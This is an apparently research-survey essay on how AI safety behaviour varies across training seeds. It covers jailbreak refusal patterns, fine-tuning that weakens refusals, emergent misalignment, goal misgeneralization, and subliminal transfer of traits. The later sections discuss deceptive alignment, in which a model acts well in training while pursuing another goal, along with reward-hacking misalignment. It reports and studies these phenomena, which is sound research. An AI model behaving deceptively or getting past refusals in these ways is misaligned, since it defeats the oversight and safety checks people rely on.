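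Repeated sampling is still necessary because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), refusal decisions flipped between sampling seeds at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, a single response gives an estimated refusal rate of either 0 or 1. With twenty responses, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.25/20), or about 0.11.

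Sampling noise also lowers the correlation between two models, so even identical models wouldn't correlate at 1. A correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904 removes this effect. First, split each model's responses to every prompt into two halves and correlate the two sets of rates. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full set is

ρ = 2h/(1 + h).

Dividing the raw correlation r between models A and B by √(ρ_A ρ_B) then gives the corrected correlation. For example, h = 0.896 gives a reliability of 0.945. Two models with that reliability and a raw correlation of 0.930 have a corrected correlation of 0.930/0.945, or 0.984.

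### Which prompts a model fails on

Chang and colleagues applied this design to jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. They started from billion-weight base models that an earlier project, DataDecide, had pretrained on 25 data recipes. Each recipe is a text collection filtered and mixed in a particular way. Each had three pretraining runs, whose seeds set both the starting weights and the data order. The team gave all 75 base models the same safety tuning with two seeds, which set only the order of the examples. They then sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 tuned models, and correlated the per-prompt non-refusal rates for every pair of models.

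| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

A new post-training seed hardly changes which prompts a model fails on. A new pretraining run lowers the correlation between models' failures by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. These three changes ranked in the same order in all 25 data recipes.

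Models that share only their architecture and safety tuning still have a correlation of 0.779, partly because some prompts are harder than others for every model to refuse. For 1,212 of the prompts, the team could estimate how much of each rate came from the request itself and how much from the general style of its wording. Subtracting both effects increased the difference between the first two rows from 0.210 to 0.525 on these prompts. The similarity between copies of one base model therefore goes well beyond the general difficulty of the prompts.

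The result also held in several checks. For one data recipe, the difference between the first two rows was 0.204 for models with 150 million weights and 0.211 for models with 300 million, compared with 0.171 for models with 1 billion. Replacing the safety data with other public datasets barely changed the difference. Two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model produced them. The difference in raw correlations was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the automated judge's, though the interval for the human figure ran from 0.036 to 0.294.

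A model's pattern of failures is specific enough to identify its pretraining run. Using a model's failure rates on all the prompts, the team always picked out the other model from the same base model among 75 candidates. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they succeeded in 98% of trials. When they tried to match models to their data recipes, using models from each recipe's other pretraining runs, they succeeded for only 24 of 50.

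### Repeating a run from its own seed

Reusing the pretraining seed made the pattern of failures only slightly more similar between runs. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed and gave both reruns the usual safety tuning. The mean correlation across the three runs was 0.844. On the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for copies of one base model, so repeating the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap. On harmless prompts, the reruns were less alike than runs with different seeds, at 0.819 against 0.851.

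Two partial reruns each combined the starting weights of one released run with the data order of another. Pairs of runs that shared only the starting weights correlated at 0.822, pairs that shared only the data order at 0.822, and pairs that shared neither at 0.823. Sharing just one of the two had no detectable effect on the correlation.

The likely cause is numerical noise from ordinary hardware, which early training amplifies. In a test, the weights of three runs from one seed differed after the first step and were about 2% apart after 100 steps. By the end of pretraining, the first full rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be. Post-training is much more repeatable. When the team repeated it on the same base models with the same seeds but divided the work differently between processors, the correlation was 0.9999. Saving the base model's weights therefore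 preserves its safety behavior far better than saving the seed.

These comparisons involve few base models. The reruns all repeat one original run, and Chang and colleagues' intervals for them reflect the choice of prompts, not the choice of runs. A rerun is still clearly much less similar to the original than a copy is (0.844 versus 0.985), but the small advantage of a shared seed is less certain.

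### How often a model fails

The data recipe has more effect on how often a model fails to refuse than on which prompts it fails to refuse. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in the non-refusal rate among three sources.

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within a data recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

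This is compatible with the correlations, because two models can fail equally often on different prompts. Whether safety behavior varies between runs therefore depends on the measure. A developer choosing training data cares about the overall failure rate, while someone checking whether a particular weakness will reappear needs to compare runs prompt by prompt.

A single model gives a poor estimate of a data recipe's average rate. Its standard error is 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the spread between the recipes' averages (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). When two recipes are compared using one model from each, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 3.44, or 4.9 points. Chang and colleagues found that such comparisons ranked the two recipes wrongly 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe.

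Averaging three independently pretrained models reduces the standard error to

3.44/√3 = 1.99 points.

Three post-training seeds on one base model reduce the standard error much less. The variance of a single model is 3.44², or 11.8. If it divides in the same ratio as the shares in the table (32 to 19), about 7.4 comes from the base model and 4.4 from the post-training seed. Averaging over the seeds divides only the post-training part by three, so the standard error is √(7.4 + 4.4/3), or about 3.0 points. Even an unlimited number of post-training seeds would leave it at 2.7.

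The more informative kind of run is also far more expensive. One pretraining run took about 745 hours of processor time, while post-training and testing one model took about 32. For a fixed budget, the standard formula for the best number of post-training seeds per base model is

√((pretraining cost/post-training cost) × (V_post/V_pre)).

Here this gives √(23 × 0.59), or between three and four. The estimate is rough because the shares have wide intervals, and the costs will differ for other models. It still suggests using two to four seeds per base model and spending any remaining money on more pretraining runs.

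The absolute rates call for more caution than the correlations. The automated judge put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but an audit of its labels lowered the estimate to 28%, because the judge misses many refusals on jailbreak prompts. A standard error in percentage points therefore applies to rates measured by this judge and may not hold for another.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The post-training seed had a small effect in that study partly because every model went through a long safety-tuning stage with the same data. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful, and how much it weakens them varies with the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the general instruction datasets Dolly and Alpaca, using five seeds for each pairing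 of model and dataset. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model carried out.

Fine-tuning substantially raised average harmfulness for all four combinations. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, so a study with only one seed could have reported either score.

Some of that range may come from sampling. With one response per prompt and an average score of 0.78, the standard deviation from sampling is at most √(0.78 × 0.22/440), or about 2 points, so five measurements of a single model would typically span less than 5 points. The observed range of 9 points is larger, but it is also the widest among many combinations and training lengths. The team tested one fine-tuned model of each kind five times and found that results for the same model varied enough to affect a researcher's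 interpretation.

The seed can also affect what researchers conclude about sampling temperature. For the Llama models, average harmfulness was higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped considerably. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers who had trained only one model might have reached a different conclusion.

### Variation that is already there after pretraining

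Base models trained from different seeds give different answers to some questions even before safety tuning. *PolyPythias* compares ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally consistent across runs, but agreement on individual answers was moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. For questions with four equally common answers, this means two runs would choose the same answer about 63% of the time (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75).

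Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size of 410 million weights, were outliers, with unusual accuracy for that size and sudden spikes in training loss. Scores for gender bias also varied widely between seeds, but the study attributes this to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias. Tests of socially important behavior often have this problem, and when a test is noisy, a large spread in scores doesn't show that the runs behave differently.

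Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds at each model size to see where the runs differ. For each position in a text, they computed the KL divergence between two models' probabilities for the next token, which is zero only if the probabilities are identical. The initial convergence between runs lasted until about step 256, while the models were learning how common each word is. The runs then diverged until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context.

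The slow convergence after that was uneven. By the end of training, runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They disagreed more on infrequent tokens than they had at initialization, even though every model had become better at predicting text. An average over ordinary text can therefore hide disagreement in unusual contexts. Jailbreak prompts are also unusual text, which may be one reason runs differ on them, but this study didn't test refusals.

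Work on cognitive biases also traces differences between fine-tuned models back to pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 biases, such as giving a different answer when a question mentions an irrelevant number. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three fine-tuning seeds per combination. The bias scores grouped more clearly by pretrained model (0.104) than by instruction dataset (0.028), on a measure of how well separated the groups are that has a maximum of 1.

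Both values are low, so neither grouping explains most of the variation. Itzhak and colleagues show that the pretrained model matters more than the instruction data. But their two pretrained models differ in architecture, size and training data, so they can't separate the effect of the pretraining run from that of its data. Chang and colleagues could separate them because they had several runs on the same data.

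Pretraining doesn't always cause the most variation. In earlier work on BERT that Chang and colleagues cite, a new pretraining seed added less disagreement on task predictions than a new fine-tuning seed. One difference is that fine-tuning BERT for a task usually adds a classification layer with random starting weights, whereas the post-training seed in Chang and colleagues' study changed only the order of the examples. To find out which stage matters for a given behavior, a developer has to measure the effect of each stage on that behavior with the training method in question.

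### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the outcome itself seems to depend on the seed. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 with GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced that result and tested 12 open models with two fine-tuning seeds. For each seed, they trained one copy on insecure code and another on secure code, then scored how well aligned each copy's answers were from 0 to 10. They measured the effect as the secure copy's score minus the insecure copy's.

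| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

Schreiber and Goldstein count the first two models as consistently misaligned and the other three as inconsistent. Six more models never showed the effect, and one had results for only one seed.

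"Inconsistent" may overstate the role of chance in training. All five models in the table have a positive effect with both seeds, and Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold with the first seed. One significant and one non-significant result don't establish that the two runs differ. The tests also treat individual responses as the unit, so they only show whether one pair of models differs. Two seeds are too few to estimate how much the effect would vary over many runs.

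The seed also affected when the misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping fine-tuning early, at a checkpoint where the model has learned the task but isn't yet misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, the last such checkpoint with one seed was step 24 of 40, when the model had learned 97% of the task. With the other seed, it was step 12, when the model had learned 75%. A developer who found a safe stopping point in one run and reused it in the next could end up with a misaligned model, so each run needs its own checks.

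Other studies of emergent misalignment provide little information about variation between seeds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 5.3%, 4.3% and 2.3% for three seeds after 375 steps on insecure code. The interval for the 5.3% rate is 0% to 15%, so the differences between seeds could easily be measurement noise. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) covered 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, but they trained only one seed for each combination, and the uncertainty they report doesn't include variation between runs.

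Comparing results across papers can't show how much safety behavior varies between seeds, because the papers also use different data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), emergent misalignment and its reversal were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples, such as response length. If two research groups get different results, the cause may be their data rather than their seeds.

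### Loss barriers and safety in the same pairs

No study appears to have measured both the loss barrier and the safety behavior of the same pairs of runs. In a similar study, Juneja and colleagues related barriers between BERT models to the use of shortcuts, but their models had no safety tuning. Chang and colleagues report distances between the weights of their reruns, which can't substitute for barrier measurements.

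Two other studies come close. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping to reach a different minimum with less misalignment. No schedule gave clearly better alignment at an equal or lower training loss. They could not tell whether the runs had reached the same minimum or different minima that all cause misalignment. Measuring the loss barriers between the runs would have helped answer this. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduces a method that plots a safety score instead of the loss along the straight line between two sets of weights. Applying this method to two runs that differ only in their seed would show whether the networks on the line between them still refuse harmful requests.

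Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their safety-tuned models, so a direct test is already possible. Their 25 data recipes provide 75 pairs of base models that share their data but not their pretraining run. A researcher could match each pair, including rotations of the residual stream, measure the remaining barrier on ordinary text, and check whether pairs with lower barriers also fail on more of the same prompts. Comparing copies of one base model with separate runs would not be a reliable test. Copies almost certainly have both lower barriers and more similar refusals, but sharing a pretraining run could cause both without any direct link between them.

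Until someone does this, the height of the loss barrier between two language models is not evidence of whether they refuse the same requests.

### How many runs a claim needs

The number of runs depends on the claim. The table gives rough minimums, and the calculations follow it.

| Claim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| This model refuses these prompts at this rate | One, with repeated responses |
| A training method shifts a score in a particular direction | Six, if all six shift the same way |
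| One method is safer than another | Four of each, if every run of one beats every run of the other |
| Two data recipes differ by 5 points in non-refusal rate | Eight base models for each |
| Two data recipes differ by 3 points in non-refusal rate | Twenty-one base models for each |
| Fewer than 5% of runs show a certain behavior | Fifty-nine, if none of them shows it |

If a method had no real effect, each run would be equally likely to shift the score up or down. Three runs would all shift it the same way a quarter of the time, and six about 3% of the time. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) is a good example of careful reporting with only three runs. Training a particular response style increased stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points across three seeds. The gap between the largest and smallest effects is larger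 than the smallest effect, so the paper reports a range and does not estimate the variability between runs.

A permutation test compares two methods by measuring how often a random division of the runs into two groups would separate them as strongly as the real one. Three runs of each method allow only 20 divisions, and two of them are as extreme as a perfect separation, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. With four runs of each, the minimum is 2/70, or 0.03. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misalignment that arises from reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model), had four or five runs per condition, so its p-values could be as low as 0.008. Its main error bars pooled the evaluation samples from all runs, which can understate the variation between runs, so it added tests that reduce each run to a single score. Any study with several runs can do the same without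 extra training.

The figures for data recipes use Chang and colleagues' standard error of 3.44 points for one model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% threshold, each recipe needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3.44²/d²

base models, with one post-training seed each. Another model size, prompt set or judge would have a different standard error, so a small pilot study should come first.

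Claims that a behavior never occurs require the most runs to support. If 5% of runs show a behavior, there is a 77% chance that none of five runs will show it. With 59 runs, that chance falls to 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Outliers at about that rate are realistic, since *PolyPythias* reports two among its 50 runs.

The runs also have to differ at the stage the claim covers. Fifty-nine post-training runs with different seeds on one base model support a claim about that base model, but they count as only one run as evidence about other pretraining runs.

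## Judging whether a learned goal would recur in another run

A test can count refusals directly, but identifying a goal requires comparing behavior across different situations. Suppose a developer trains a game-playing agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that seeks coins and an agent that simply runs to the right earn the same reward, and they behave differently only when someone moves the coin. Here, a learned goal means the outcome that a system's behavior pursues when outcomes that coincided in training, such as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, no longer do.

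Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward used in training the intended objective and the reward that the agent appears to pursue afterwards the behavioral objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment earns little reward because it competently pursues something else. To distinguish this from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

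p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · prior(R),  p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · prior(d).

The first sum runs over an agent's possible goals R, and the second over fixed policies d without goals. In a small grid world, one policy walked to the square where the goal had been during training, and its path was about 8 million times as likely under the agent explanation. Another policy had memorized a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, and the method gave a 7% probability that it was an agent. In larger environments the sums become intractable, so researchers instead build a situation in which the candidate goals lead to different behavior, and watch what the system does.

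Loss barriers do not measure goals directly. If two goals give the same loss on a dataset, comparing losses on that dataset cannot distinguish them. A barrier on new data shows how the loss changes between two networks, but not which goal either network learned.

### Training data that fit many solutions

The coin example is a case of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently outside that distribution.

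One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an infectious period of D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. An infectious period of 5 days with β = 0.3 gives growth of 10% a day, and so does a period of 20 days with β = 0.15. But in a population with no immunity, the share infected at the peak is

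1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD,

which is about 6% in the first case and 30% in the second. A fitting procedure that sees only the early data will return one or the other depending on where it starts.

Neural networks that differ only in their random seed can perform equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in their seed. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict which networks would do better. They also fine-tuned BERT to score how similar two sentences are, using 20 seeds for each of five pretraining runs. The models did about equally well on the task, but the correlation between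 their gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

If the training data favor the wrong feature, identically trained models should all have the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Finding a wrong goal in a single run therefore doesn't show whether the training recipe reliably produces that goal or whether it was an accident of that run.

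### Experiments in which the goal is visible

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the game CoinRun and then placed the coin at random. Consistently across several seeds, the agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins throughout it. So the wrong goal recurred reliably across runs with the same training setup, but a small change to the training data made it much less common.

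Even in this simple game, the goal one infers for the agent depends on whether one examines its actor, which chooses moves, or its critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest value to positions beside the end wall, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor moved the agent straight through it in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached it. Anyone comparing two runs should therefore state whether they are comparing actions or internal estimates.

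In a second game, the agents' apparent preference depended on the choice of test. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for color over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the maze so that a training run took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed. Most of them also chose the yellow gem over a red line. When the same agents were offered a green line instead, many chose the line and others still chose the gem, and most remained competent. Runs that behave alike on one test may therefore differ on another that hasn't been tried.

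The likely explanation is that the agents see an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that learned to find the line through the green channel can still find a green line, but not a red one on a black background. The apparent choice between color and shape was largely an arbitrary choice of channel, but an agent's preference between red and green lines explained only 56% of the variance in its choice between the gem and the red line.

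Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such agents arise at a rate of 1 in 512, a developer would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Language models can learn different rules too. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The correct, hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler, linear rule moves the first auxiliary instead, which gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules fit every question in the training data, so all the models scored 100% on ordinary test data.

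The training data also included statements to copy, and these affected which rule the models learned. Center-embedded sentences, which have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the example, were the important ones. Without them, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. With only center-embedded sentences to copy, the models strongly tended to learn the hierarchical rule. When the data mixed center-embedded and simpler sentences, the outcome depended on the seed. Runs that stabilized ended with accuracy near either 0% or 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Other runs kept switching between the rules during training, while their ordinary accuracy stayed steady.

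The number of distinct sentence structures in the center-embedded statements also mattered. With fewer than 5, the models memorized the structures. With 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably adopted the hierarchical rule. These are tiny models with a vocabulary of 72, and Qin and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to larger ones. But the results show that models with the same architecture can learn either a rule that recurs in every run or one that changes with the seed, depending on the data.

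### Path dependence and deceptive alignment

Hubinger and Hebbar (2022) define path dependence in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. Similar runs converge on the same solution when path dependence is low, whatever happens along the way, but small early differences can lead to models that generalize differently when it is high. Hubinger and Hebbar ask whether properties such as a model's goal and its deceptiveness would vary between runs, and remain mostly agnostic.

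Whether a learned goal would recur in another run matters for estimating how likely deceptive alignment is, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue a different goal later. During training, such a model behaves just like one that has the intended goal. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) therefore argues that which of the two models training produces depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training process to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well.

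If path dependence is high, whether a model becomes deceptive depends heavily on the order in which it learns things. A model first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. If these become accurate before the model understands that it is in training, deception doesn't improve performance, so gradient descent doesn't push the model toward it. If the model gains that understanding while its goal is still wrong, it can score better by acting as if it had the intended goal. Hubinger thinks a model is very unlikely to learn a complex goal accurately before it understands that it is in training. Robert Kirk objects in the comments that a model's goals and knowledge probably draw on the same internal concepts, so the goals could improve smoothly as the knowledge does, which would make deception less likely.

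If path dependence is low, the order in which a model learns things doesn't matter, only which kind of model the training process favors overall. Carlsmith also warns, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, that arguments about the path may turn out to be irrelevant.

Path dependence also changes what a probability of deception means. Hubinger's rough guess was a 70% chance that language models, scaled up indefinitely, would eventually become deceptively aligned. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% applied to one training recipe. With no path dependence, either every run is deceptive or none is, so the chance that ten runs include an honest model is 30%. If each run is an independent draw, the chance is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Extra runs would therefore help a developer with a reliable test for deception only if runs can turn out differently.

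The evidence on path dependence is mixed. For low path dependence, Hubinger cites grokking, in which a network memorizes for a long time and then converges on an exact general algorithm. Other work found that gradient descent is about as likely to reach a given solution as sampling random weights and keeping only those that perform well. For high path dependence, Hubinger cites fine-tuned copies of BERT that generalize very differently, and reinforcement learning, where the same setup can succeed with one seed and fail with another, partly because an agent's early behavior affects the experience it later learns from. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence.

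Hubinger also gives the example of a classifier trained on colored shapes, which reportedly always generalizes by color. The green-line result shows how fragile such a regularity can be. The differences in refusals between pretraining runs are also evidence against assuming low path dependence for safety behavior. A commenter on Hubinger and Hebbar's post sensibly suggests that path dependence varies between training processes, and adds that low path dependence is hard to establish for any of them because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on essentially all inputs.

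The grammar experiments also complicate the idea of a single scale from low to high path dependence. If training is highly path-dependent, a model's state midway through should be a good guide to how it ends. The unstable grammar models differed between seeds, yet the rule a model followed at one checkpoint could be gone by the next. It makes little sense to ask whether such a model's rule would recur in another run until the rule has stopped changing in this one.

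### Does a shared basin imply low path dependence?

Hubinger and Hebbar list an abundance of low-loss paths between different solutions as one possible reason for low path dependence. But training doesn't necessarily follow such a path. Where the loss is flat, the gradient is close to zero, so gradient descent barely moves the weights. In the two-weight model described earlier, a flat line joins solutions that use different inputs, yet plain gradient descent stays at whichever solution its starting weights lead to. Path dependence is complete in that model even though the solutions share a basin.

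In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Kirk suggests that a training process is approximately path-independent if it always produces linearly connected models. Kirk reads the results on BERT, RoBERTa and T5 as showing that longer pretraining makes fine-tuned copies more connected. Large language models see most of their data only once, so Kirk expects fine-tuning them to give more varied results.

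The argument has weaknesses at both steps. Longer pretraining did not reliably lower the barriers in the experiments of Juneja and colleagues or Kwok and colleagues. Even if Lubana and colleagues are right that a barrier implies different mechanisms, the absence of one doesn't imply shared mechanisms. Kirk does call the argument speculative and says experiments could test it.

The single-basin conjecture has the same limitation. Even if it held for every run of a recipe, it would show only that reordering neurons can remove the barriers in training loss, and training loss does not distinguish the candidate goals. The table shows what comparing two runs can establish once a researcher has matched the networks and tested their goals.

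| Barrier after matching | Goals in tests | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | The goal recurred in this pair | Whether a third run, or a pair with less shared history, would agree |
| None | Different | The goal can vary within one basin | How often each goal arises |
| Remains | Same | The goal can recur without a known low-loss line | Whether the search missed a good match, and whether the goals differ in untested situations |
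| Remains | Different | The goal varies between runs | Whether the barrier has anything to do with it |

If two connected networks have the same goal but split late in training from one checkpoint, they may have inherited both the goal and the basin from it. Such a pair shows that the goal survives a change of data order in the last part of training, but provides little evidence about whether the goal would recur in a run trained from scratch.

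Connected networks with different goals are direct evidence that the training loss doesn't determine which goal a network learns. The useful response is to add training situations that distinguish between the goals, as the randomly placed coins did. Testing the mixed networks along the line would also show where the behavior changes from one goal to the other.

When two runs learn the same goal, a loss barrier between them is, if anything, better evidence that the goal would recur than the absence of one, because the runs appear to have ended in different regions and still learned the same goal from the same recipe. CoinRun agents trained from different seeds may be an example, though Langosco and colleagues did not report barriers.

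A barrier between two runs that learned different goals fits Lubana and colleagues' conjecture and resembles the BERT clusters. But a barrier is evidence that the goals differ only if barriers are less common between runs with the same goal. Suppose a barrier remains in 95% of pairs with different goals and 90% of pairs with the same goal. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the goals differ by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. The real percentages are unknown. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze would be a good place to measure them, because 100 agents give 4,950 pairs and each agent's preference is easy to identify.

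### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a different kind of evidence about how models store dispositions. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data that have nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Instruct the teacher to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random numbers.
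2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune the student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model sometimes said "cat" far more often after training if it had the same base model as its teacher, but not if the two had started from different random weights.

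They explain the result with an argument about gradients. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and a small change v gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the table of how much each output on some input changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on that input then differ from the student's by about Jv. One training step of size η that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes its weights by

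Δ = η JᵀJv.

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

v · Δ = η‖Jv‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or not at all. If v came from a gradient step on some loss, the student's step lowers that loss too, to a first approximation. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) spells out in its own derivation, the argument relies on teacher and student having the same J, which shared starting weights guarantee.

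For example, suppose a teacher and a student each have a single weight w, which produces a number output of 2w and a cat output of 3w, and both start at w = 1. Raising the teacher's weight to 1.1 raises its number output from 2 to 2.2 and its cat output from 3 to 3.3. A student that learns to match the number output of 2.2 must also move to w = 1.1, so its cat output rises to 3.3. Now take a second student whose number output is 2u and whose cat output is 5 − 2u. At u = 1, it gives the same outputs as the first student did before training. Learning the same number output moves it to u = 1.1, which lowers its cat output to 2.8 instead of raising it.

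The argument doesn't strictly require identical weights. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher's base model with its neurons in a different order, gradient descent makes the same changes in that order, and the student still acquires the trait. Transfer therefore depends on how the weights connect one behavior to another rather than on the network's location in weight space.

The calculation covers only one small step, so it doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep pointing the same way. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tests this on a handwritten-digit classifier and finds that the effect persists over many steps.

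Sharing a base model helps a lot, but newer results show that it isn't necessary. The table adds two comparisons to the Pythia results from Tang and colleagues given earlier. It also gives the median rise in the probability of the animal's name among the runs that exceeded every control.

| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
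| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Starting weights mattered less in OLMo models. When the models shared only pretraining data, 48% of runs exceeded every control, compared with 37% when they shared only starting weights. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. These results contradict *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must share starting weights because they need to connect a bias to their outputs in the same way.

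Part of the signal is also simpler than that account suggests. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of one base model survived, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. They also found that the released PolyPythia models meant to have different starting weights did not, and retrained their own. It is worth checking the weights before using those models to study the effect of a new start.

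Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. In their experiments it was strongest with medium-sized LoRA adapters and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when fine-tuning all the weights of Pythia-160M, so full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent it. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model, trained to continue a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. A test that uses the wrong context can therefore mostly miss a disposition that the model has.

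Several studies suggest that the student stores the trait as a shift along a particular direction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which adding a single vector to the model's internal signals closely imitated the effect of the teacher's instruction, and the student learned a similar vector. The paper itself identifies traits from the student's adapter using directions computed from the base model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also treats the trait as drift that accumulates during fine-tuning. Related traits seem to share some of this structure. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that favored one trait also raised the student's preference for similar traits, sometimes by more than it raised the preference for the original.

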